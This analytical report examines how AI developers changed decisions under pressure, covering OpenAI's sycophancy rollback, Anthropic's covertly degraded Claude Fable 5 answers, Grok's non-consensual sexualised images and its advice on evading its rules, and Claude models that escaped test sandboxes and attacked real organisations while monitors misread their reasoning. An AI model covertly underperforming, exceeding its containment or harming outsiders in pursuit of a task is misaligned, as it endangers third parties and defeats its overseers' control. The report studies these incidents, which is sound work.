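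OpenAI conceded little in principle by treating the complaint as a failure of measurement, because its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and critics were asking the company to enforce its own standard. The outcome fits Cyert and March's account, in which firms respond to complaints when the complaints lead managers to adopt a new measure. An earlier plan could also explain the training pause of August 2026, but not the rollback, because OpenAI had finished releasing the update only three days before. Staff watched user feedback among other signals that weekend, and OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up. It did not disclose how much the complaints contributed compared with its own monitoring.

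There is little public evidence that OpenAI has applied the rule to later releases. The promise to announce changes is the easiest to check. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records changes as small as how long a model thinks before answering. But OpenAI also kept release notes before April 2025, and admitted that they had contained too little information, so having a log doesn't show that it kept the promise. The promise to block launches is harder to check. The best evidence would be a model with good scores that OpenAI held back because testers disliked it, but a company has little reason to publicise such a decision.

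### The revolt over GPT-4o's removal

A different group of users soon wanted nearly the opposite. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many paying customers had grown attached to the older model and demanded it back, and OpenAI gave way within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). It restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). These users valued a warmth that critics of GPT-4o found ingratiating, though they were not defending the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn.

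The rules OpenAI promised in May did not clearly cover this case. They concerned the behaviour of a model it was about to launch, but this problem came from removing an existing model. Someone who talked to GPT-4o every evening experienced its removal as a sudden change in ChatGPT's personality, regardless of what tests of GPT-5 had found.

In a post of 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move "key use cases, like creative ideation" to a new model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI was describing as a scheduling need and a product preference an attachment that some users called love. Fortune (2026) quotes one user who wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o made them feel it. A company can extend a deadline or add a friendlier tone far more easily than it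 can respond to that kind of attachment.

OpenAI did both. It said that the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. These changes went beyond a delay, but the complaints were not their only cause, since OpenAI had already written in April 2025 that users would be able to choose from several default personalities.

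In the same post, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Its main evidence was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune estimated could be about 100,000 people. If OpenAI counted all users but offered the model only to subscribers, the percentage also understates how popular the model was among people who could use it. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers, which is still a small minority but large enough to complain loudly.

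These users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the announced date and kept it available through the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. The August reversal had lasted six months. It changed one decision but not OpenAI's practice of retiring older models once most people have moved to newer ones. OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1, which the August feedback had helped to shape, from ChatGPT on 11 March.

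The February dispute suggests that the sycophancy episode had at least one lasting effect. Users complained about guardrails that OpenAI had added to GPT-5.2 to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kinds of social relationships that people had formed with GPT-4o. In May 2025 the company had written that the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. The guardrails are consistent with that promise, and OpenAI lost some goodwill by keeping them. It was also under pressure to loosen them, and in the January post it promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses".

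### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's reversal concerned a restriction that most users would never have encountered. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model, Mythos 5, with additional safeguards for general use. The safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry used classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic handled distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another, the same way.

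Fable 5 handled requests about building frontier language models differently. It would still answer them, but less well than it could, and the limit would "not be visible to the user". This was on page 13 of a 319-page system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic has since replaced the wording, but Willison (2026) preserved it. Anthropic listed three ways to limit the answers: altering the user's prompt, using steering vectors (adjustments to a model's internal activity that push its behaviour in a chosen direction), and fine-tuning a small part of the model. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

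Anthropic restricted this work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. It hid the restriction because the people it most wanted to stop were also the most willing to break its terms of service, which already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it hid the safeguard so that it could release the model quickly with very few false positives, meaning harmless requests that the safeguard treats as forbidden. It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a long commentary on the system card, explains that evaders who see a notice know the classifier has caught their request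 and can reword it until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, the classifier has to catch many more borderline requests, including innocent ones.

### The objections, and the one Anthropic answered

Within hours, researchers objected, including safety specialists who usually sided with Anthropic. Their complaints fell into two groups, and the company responded very differently to each.

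Many objected to the deception. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the model in his own field. He called any AI that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". Others worried about academic research. If a university team tested how well Fable 5 writes code for training large models and got poor results, it could not tell whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had suppressed it, so the measurement would be useless.

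Mowshowitz thought some critics overreacted but agreed that the secrecy was a serious mistake. Weakening 0.03% of answers does little direct harm, but anyone who gets a strange answer about machine learning may suspect sabotage. Mowshowitz argued that triggering the safeguard ten times as often, in ten times as many organisations, would do less damage if users could see it. On that view, users would have no reason to suspect their other answers.

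Other critics objected to the restriction itself and to the power it gave Anthropic. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that the company could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

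Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced it would make the limit visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, describes the new arrangement. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request about frontier development goes to an Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. In the API, the request fails by default and the customer receives a reason. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

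This change almost completely addressed the complaint about deception but did nothing about the complaint about power, because the restriction stayed. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop the whole category of refusals. In the revised card, Anthropic kept its earlier reason for the restriction, the danger of accelerating other developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) quotes a Brookings Institution fellow who thought Chinese developers might now find it nearly impossible to use the model to speed up their own work.

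Anthropic had restated the objections as a problem of visibility and balance, which it already weighed when designing safeguards. The question of who should be allowed to use the best models for AI research fit neither category, and the apology left it out. Luhmann's theory predicts this kind of selective response. But a company seeking profit would have done much the same, since the restriction hinders competitors and the secrecy was upsetting customers. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch, so it had commercial reasons to end the dispute quickly. Mowshowitz thought competition and safety were probably both reasons for the restriction, and we cannot tell which mattered more from the fact that Anthropic kept it.

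The evidence that outsiders caused the reversal is unusually good. Anthropic abandoned the hidden version during the outcry, soon after launching it, and called its choice wrong instead of presenting the change as planned. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to Fable on national security grounds, but Anthropic announced that order on 12 June, after the reversal.

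### A setting or a premise?

The change began as a new setting for one safeguard, but Anthropic went further in its statement, telling users that they "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why". Applied consistently, that principle would rule out hidden limits in future models. Anthropic did not announce a formal rule requiring this or assign anyone to enforce one.

Anthropic's later conduct is mildly encouraging. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, an Anthropic help page from autumn 2026, describes visible switching for both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. So the company kept the visible design for at least one further model, after the public anger had died down. The restriction on frontier development still covers tasks such as designing AI chips and the infrastructure for training a model across many machines. Anthropic also partly solved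 the probing problem that had led it to choose secrecy. It charges for requests that this classifier blocks before the model has produced any output, which makes repeated attempts to find the boundary more expensive.

Outsiders cannot easily verify that no hidden limits remain. Mowshowitz points out that every AI company inhibits some answers through training in ways that users never see. In June the critics learned of the hidden limit only because Anthropic disclosed it. A developer that considered only how that disclosure hurt Anthropic might write vaguer system cards, which would be worse for researchers than the original policy. Lambert credited Anthropic for the quick change but wrote on 11 June that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

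Anthropic had carefully examined how the hidden version affected the model. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures that looked like distress, so staff tracked signs of distress and found no increase in the version they launched. They also interviewed the model about the safeguards and reported that they had resolved its central concerns before launch. The apology does not mention a comparable effort to learn how human researchers would react. Anthropic's mistake therefore resembles OpenAI's in April 2025, when OpenAI's launch process measured several things well but gave too little weight to the one that caused the trouble.

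### Why the companies could move so fast

Both companies had a replacement ready. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o, and Anthropic could extend the Opus fallback it already used for cybersecurity and biology. On launch day, Lambert had asked why Anthropic did not use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, and the company adopted nearly the same thing. He may have influenced the choice, but it was also the available fix closest to Anthropic's existing practice, which is where Cyert and March would expect a firm to look. Neither company had to give up an important goal. OpenAI still wanted a model that people liked, and Anthropic still wanted to keep competitors from using Fable 5 to catch up.

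Meta could also fall back on its existing terms when it retreated over new ones for business customers, but it retreated in stages and under legal pressure. *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026) reports that the first version, announced in October 2026, would have let Meta use content from the websites of businesses with accounts on its platforms to "research, train" and improve its products. News publishers feared that Meta would train AI on their journalism without paying. Meta insisted that the terms were "not about scraping news sites", in a statement quoted by The Indian Express. On 16 October it removed the word "train" and limited the use to advertising and business products, and a week later it postponed the start from 30 October to 20 November, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms* (2026).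 A court in Oslo then temporarily blocked the terms, Britain's competition regulator opened an investigation, and on 5 November Meta put them on hold. Norwegian publishers had asked for more, including a separate, voluntary and paid agreement for any use of journalism in AI products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta pauses rules that critics say could let it scrape news sites* (2026). Meta has not agreed to that. In *Our Approach to Updating Our Commercial Terms of Service* (2026), it promised to consult publishers and discuss revised terms with them in early 2027, so it has not abandoned the plan. Its older advertising terms remain in force, and Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026) found that these already let Meta crawl an advertiser's website for "research and training" whenever the advertiser places an order.

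## Regulators' threats and quiet supervision: Grok images and the UK privacy review

The users and researchers who changed decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic had no power to punish either company. In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced governments that could fine it or block its product. People on X, Musk's social network, had been using xAI's chatbot Grok to digitally undress real women and children in photographs, and xAI restricted the chatbot twice within a week. Meanwhile, Britain's privacy regulator was partway through a much quieter review of how ten other developers handle personal data.

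### From "legacy media lies" to a technical block

Grok answers requests inside X, where anyone can see the images it makes. In summer 2025 xAI gave it an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, and in December it opened its image tools to all users, according to a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, or about 270,000 a day, and that more than 20,000 of the images appeared to show children. AI Forensics looked at 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found people in "minimal attire" in 53%, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Its figure of 2% for people who looked 18 or younger is rough because it used another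 AI model to judge ages.

AP reported that journalists who asked about the images at first received only the reply "legacy media lies". X said that it removed illegal content and that anyone who used Grok to make such content would face consequences, according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*.

On Monday 5 January Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, contacted X and gave it until Friday 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. On Thursday the prime minister, Keir Starmer, threatened unspecified action. The European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On Friday Grok began to refuse image requests from anyone who did not pay.

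AP noticed fewer explicit images that day, but subscribers paying $8 a month could still make them. A Commission spokesman said "we don't want to see such images", whether paid or unpaid. Starmer's spokesman called the change insulting to victims and said it showed X could move quickly when it wanted to.

In the following days Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the Philippines prepared to do the same. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, lists the duties at issue, which include removing illegal content quickly and assessing the risk of such content before making significant changes to a service. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

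California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on Wednesday 14 January. Later that day xAI announced its second restriction. Wagner's *XAI blocks Grok from making sexualized images of real people after backlash* quotes its two rules. The Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whoever asked. Grok would also no longer generate images of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where such images are illegal.

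The British government and Ofcom welcomed this, but Ofcom continued its investigation to find out what had gone wrong. Bonta urged xAI to make sure the harassment stopped. That month, the Commission opened an investigation into how X had assessed and limited the risks of putting Grok on its platform, as Libnanews' *Grok* notes.

### How consent dropped out

Critics objected that Grok sexualised people without their consent. xAI reframed this objection twice. It first treated the problem as anonymous misuse and defended the limit to subscribers as a way to hold abusers accountable. It then treated the problem as a violation of a particular country's law.

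If a man uploads a photograph of a colleague in her winter coat, asks for her in a bikini, and adds that she has not agreed, critics think her refusal is enough reason to reject the request. Under xAI's rules, the answer depends on whether he uses the Grok account on X, whether he is editing a picture or generating a new one, and which country he is in. Reuters tried something similar in early February and found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users explicitly warned that the subjects did not consent, according to The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX*. xAI had used the critics' term in January when it declared "zero tolerance" for "non-consensual" nudity, but Grok did not reliably refuse requests for sexualised images of people who had not consented.

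However, the rule on editing, as xAI worded it, had no geographical limit, so it also covered countries where the images were legal. A company that cared only about local law could have written a narrower rule, although a single worldwide rule is also simpler to run.

Tying a restriction to local law gives legislators some control over it. In early December 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their permission. *UE prohíbe deepfakes sexuales sin consentimiento y regula apps*, published by Mejor Informado, reports that the outcry over Grok prompted the ban. If xAI applies its January rule consistently, it should now block such images throughout the EU without debating again whether they are acceptable. Unlike xAI's rules, the ban also makes consent the test.

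### Did the threats force the change?

Another explanation is that bans and legal liability forced xAI to act, so its choice of terms hardly matters. The timing supports this. The company dismissed journalists, then introduced its first restriction on the day of a regulator's deadline and its second within hours of California's announcement. We would also expect a company trying to limit its legal exposure to adopt a rule that varies with local law.

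Fines alone are a weaker threat than their maximum size suggests. If a company had qualifying revenue of £2 billion, Ofcom could fine it at most £200 million. Executives who thought there was a one-in-ten chance of the maximum would face an expected loss of £20 million, perhaps years later. A country that blocks the product immediately cuts off all revenue from users there, and neighbouring countries can do the same. Malaysia and Indonesia may therefore have worried xAI more than Ofcom did, although xAI has not said so.

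Concern about liability is a poor explanation for the first restriction, which limited Grok to subscribers. An illegal image is still illegal if the person who requested it paid, and Virginia later argued that charging for the tools let Musk's companies profit from the abuse. The restriction reduced the number of images on public view, so it makes more sense as a response to embarrassment.

xAI's separate Grok app and website are a further test. When Ofcom opened its investigation, it said that it could not examine the creation of illegal images there, because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that a chatbot escapes the Act if its users interact only with the bot, it does not search several websites, and it cannot generate pornography. Yet Ofcom reported in October that after "engagement" in January xAI had also restricted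 images of real people in revealing clothing on the standalone service. Fear of an Ofcom fine cannot easily explain that. Fear of other countries' laws could, and so could the prospect that Parliament would close the gap.

Liability explains the timing of xAI's response better than its content. xAI responded within days of Ofcom's first contact and made a broader fix after governments rejected its first one, so governments influenced the content as well as the timing. But they wanted the images to stop, and Grok was still making them in February.

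A commercial motive may explain why xAI gave up so little. Virginia and Oregon allege that Musk and his colleagues deliberately used sexual content to win users for a lagging product. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) quotes Virginia's complaint as calling the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". No court has ruled on the allegation. If it is true, xAI had to give up something it wanted, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to do when they quickly reversed course.

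### Eleven months of investigations

In October Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law. The Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, warned that failing to enforce existing law in such a clear case would weaken it in harder ones. The EU had fined X in December 2025, but for poor advertising transparency and for restricting researchers' access to data. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that the fine led to a plan of specific changes, which an outside auditor must check. An EU advisory board still thought the plan insufficient.

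SpaceX, another Musk company, acquired xAI in February and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. Meanwhile, lawsuits multiplied. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November and New Mexico on 1 December, and more than a dozen individuals have brought their own cases. New Mexico's suit names Musk personally and alleges that the companies ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). In a case brought by the British MP Jess Asato, the company argues that obviously fictitious images cannot breach anyone's privacy. SpaceX is also suing at least two people it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, which is consistent with its original claim that the users are to blame.

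Evidence since February suggests that the restrictions still failed at times. Virginia's investigators found that Grok applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes told users how to get round them. The investigators were building a case against the company, but their finding agrees with Reuters' independent one. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. This is weaker evidence about the new filters, because a site can keep hosting images that it would no longer generate. The company maintains that it tightened its protections promptly after learning of the misuse.

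There is less evidence that the premises behind such decisions have changed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far had assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents that suggest Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. A filter on bikini pictures doesn't determine who at xAI could delay the next image tool, or on what grounds.

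Ofcom's investigation led to changes before it reached a verdict. Ofcom used its powers to demand information and discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed this, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case. xAI also stopped people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with standalone Grok's image tools, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. These restrictions again depend on location. Pornography can bring a chatbot under the Act, so liability is a plausible motive here.

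Separately, X promised Ofcom in May that it would review users' reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. It must submit its figures every quarter for a year, so this is a structural coupling as well as a promise. The first figures met both targets, but the targets only measure how quickly X reviews reports, and Ofcom still doubts that X takes down enough of the illegal material.

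### The privacy regulator's quieter approach

In 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, began supervising developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. It chose eleven companies based on how likely they were to break the law, their share of the British market and their use of risky training data. On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of them had "made, or committed to make" changes. The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

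The companies could easily interpret the ICO's demands, because the demands were about legality and the companies employ privacy lawyers to handle them. Much of the review concerned "legitimate interests", a legal ground on which a company may use personal data without asking permission. The company must have a genuine purpose, need the data to achieve it, and show that people's interests do not outweigh it. Developers usually record this reasoning in a written assessment.

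Many of the assessments were poor. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the regulator's report, says that developers had not named a specific purpose for each type of data at each stage of building a model. They lacked evidence that they needed the data and did not explain whether something less intrusive, such as artificially generated data, would have worked. Privacy notices were vague and scattered, and often did not make clear whether they covered the developer's own users or people whose details it had collected elsewhere. Many developers knew too little about whether their training data contained personal information, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*.

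### How much was paperwork

Most of the changes were to documents. Developers updated their assessments and published or rewrote privacy notices. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic revised its privacy policy for people who do not use its products, to explain why it processes their data at each stage of developing a model. Apple said it would add details of its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its documentation. The ICO's headline figure of ten counts both companies, although Apple had only promised a change.

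Two kinds of change came closer to affecting what developers do. Some developers improved, or promised to improve, how they handle requests from people who want to see their data or object to its use. This helps people who make requests only if staff can find their data in an enormous training set. Developers also agreed to supply evidence that their safeguards work, which may require them to run tests. Neither the ICO nor the law firms report that a developer deleted training data, retrained a model or stopped using a data source.

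Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* is sceptical, pointing out that existing law already covered all of the ICO's concerns, so the companies had in effect promised to obey the law. The ICO also accepted that current training methods make compliance technically difficult, and it is taking the problem to the government. The difficulty is greatest for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. TLT reports that the ICO thinks developers probably process such data unless they can prove otherwise, although the law permits this only in limited circumstances. Where none of these applies, the ICO recommended that developers avoid collecting the data or filter it out, whereas a stricter regulator might have ordered them to stop training until they had done so.

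Paperwork can still become a premise in later decisions. Suppose a developer writes in an assessment that it needs personal data from the web to teach a model ordinary conversation. A year later, an engineer proposes adding the archive of a forum for cancer patients. The assessment has changed a decision if a company lawyer compares the proposal with it and rejects the proposal, but not if the lawyer simply adds "medical conversation" to the list of purposes. The ICO says it is monitoring whether the companies keep their commitments, but the public has no example of either outcome yet.

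The ICO has got companies to change their practices before, through narrower interventions. In January 2026 it credited its work with changes to AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and said its interventions had stopped some data processing until companies could meet their legal obligations (ICO, 2026). This is a regulator's account of its own success, but it is easier to check whether a company has stopped processing data than whether it now weighs privacy properly.

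### Why X and xAI were missing

xAI was the eleventh company. The ICO paused its supervision when it opened a formal investigation into Grok, and that investigation is still under way. According to Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, it covers both X and xAI, and concerns their use of personal data and Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and video. The ICO said it would keep working with developers that engage constructively and would intervene against those that expose people to avoidable harm.

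The record of ten out of ten makes quiet supervision look more effective than it was, because the company in the most serious trouble had left the group. For the same reason, we cannot conclude that cooperation works better than threats, or the reverse. The ICO asked ten companies to explain a practice they could continue, while governments asked xAI to give up a feature that may have been attracting users. Each approach got roughly what was easiest for the companies to give. The ICO obtained better documents and some promises over two years, while the threats against xAI took less than two weeks to produce a filter that worked some of the time.

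## Letters from Congress to Anthropic

A member of the US Congress has less power over a developer than Ofcom or the ICO. Congressional committees can compel a company to produce documents, but a member writing alone can only ask and publish the letter. In 2026 two House Democrats, then in the minority, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Josh Gottheimer asked the company to drop a contract term, and it did. Greg Casar asked for evidence about tests in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. He thought the answer inadequate, but within a month of his letter Anthropic had withdrawn the explanation he challenged.

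### A contract term in Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 large organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The aim was for them to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Their agreements with Anthropic required them to keep their findings confidential. Rep. Josh Gottheimer argued in a letter to Anthropic that a large hospital or utility should be free to warn smaller ones that relied on similar software (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). He urged Anthropic to lift the restriction and let partners share their findings with trusted organisations and the government.

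On Monday 18 May Anthropic announced new terms that went further than Gottheimer had requested. Partners could also tell journalists and the public, as long as they followed the usual norms of responsible disclosure, such as leaving time for a repair. Gottheimer's office praised the company in a press release the same day for acting on his concerns.

The dates make it doubtful that Gottheimer's letter caused the change. Quartz (2026) reports that he sent it that same Monday, but Babu (2026) reports in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before. Gottheimer may have raised the matter privately first, but there is no record of this in his office's account. Pressure from financial regulators is another possible cause. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share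 Mythos findings beyond the programme*, regulators had been pushing privately for wider sharing, and Anthropic was preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system.

Anthropic also disputed Gottheimer's description. It told Reuters that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" and that the partners had asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared attackers would target them. If so, the company was relaxing a protection its partners had wanted, and it gave up little by doing so.

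The new term is a decision premise, but it permits partners to share and does not require them to, so a bank can still keep quiet. It also did not widen access to the model, although Gottheimer had pointed out how many organisations the project excluded. He had already sent Anthropic a broader letter in April, asking it to explain leaks of its source code and changes to its safety policies, as Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reported. In its May release, his office claimed no success on either issue.

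### Seventeen questions

In 2026, Claude models reached the open internet during hacking exercises in test environments that should have had no internet access, and broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found the first three incidents after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted it to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. An alignment failure is a fault in the model itself that leads it to act in ways its developer did not intend.

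Anthropic said its staff had told the models they had no internet access. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left a connection open, so the models mistook real systems for part of a simulation. Anthropic still conceded that one model, Mythos 5, had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed, and promised more training on this.

Casar and 21 other members wrote to Amodei on 10 August. They asked for the logs and answers to 17 questions by 24 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Some questions were about dates and monitoring. The members also asked whether the company would guarantee that nothing similar happened again, and whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had the necessary safeguards.

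In Question 16, the members challenged the classification. Anthropic's evidence that the models held a false belief seemed to be the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, but the company's own researchers had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. The members asked whether Anthropic had run any test that did not depend on this reasoning, such as repeating the runs with altered evidence or examining the model's internal activity.

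The members who wrote to Anthropic could not force it to reply. On the same day, 19 members asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule hearings with Amodei and Altman, and his spokesman did not respond to requests for comment, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*.

### From misconfiguration to misalignment

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline and did not change its explanation. It wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin later quoted this sentence in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz discussed on his Substack, thezvi.

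A week later, on 31 August, Anthropic gave the public a different account. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues". These were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that lets it carry on, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic described these findings as preliminary.

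Casar (2026) wrote again on 2 September and called the August reply "insufficient". Anthropic had released no logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. It had not said how often in the past year its internally used models had acted outside their authorised containers, whether anyone had warned it of the risk, or what it still did not know. It had mentioned follow-up experiments but revealed little about their results. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September and asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs until METR, an independent evaluation group, had reviewed the incidents. He also found OpenAI's reply to a similar August letter insufficient, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

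Anthropic published its full assessment on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic now judged the behaviour misaligned and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Two experiments on Mythos 5 undermined the earlier explanation. In the first, staff showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions. It could read the evidence correctly but rarely did so while pursuing its task.

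In the second, staff restarted the run just before the model committed to an attack and edited the preceding text to make it more obvious that the target was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at roughly 45%. If a false belief had been the main cause, weakening it should have reduced the attacks. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of reruns.

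Anthropic warned that the results of reruns depend on how researchers set them up, and that a model restarted midway may continue what it was already doing. The verdict also fits some models better than others. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5.

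### Why the label matters

If the cause was an open connection, the people who run Anthropic's test environments and the companies that build them are responsible for fixing it. They can verify that an environment is sealed, monitor each run, and tell the model which systems are off limits. These measures protect outsiders during tests, but they do nothing for people who later use the model. Most of the remedies Anthropic proposed in July were of this kind.

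They do not protect anyone who gives a model internet access on purpose. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

If the cause lies in the model, the people who train and test it have to act. They may need to find reinforcement learning exercises that rewarded cheating, and fix or remove them. They may also need a test that could hold back the next model's release. Anthropic has since added pre-release tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted limits. In a recreation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which Anthropic still found concerning. In its summary of the tests, Anthropic does not say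 what result would stop a release.

The two kinds of remedy also depend on each other. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

The July label protected the reputation of the models, which are what Anthropic sells, but it was not just an excuse. Casar had raised the possibility of negligence, and Anthropic was admitting carelessness when it said it had left a connection open.

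Not all the work on training followed from the new label. In April, months before it disclosed anything, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including some that let models cheat. Neither Casar nor the relabelling can explain that freeze. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused the riskier environments for several weeks and built a system to block escape attempts. Concern about containment could explain that pause.

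### What changed Anthropic's mind

The best evidence that the letters influenced Anthropic is the close match between the September assessment and question 16. In that question, Casar's group asked for tests that did not rely on the model's own account, and suggested reruns and an examination of its internal activity. Anthropic used both methods, then conceded that the concern about relying on the model's account was valid.

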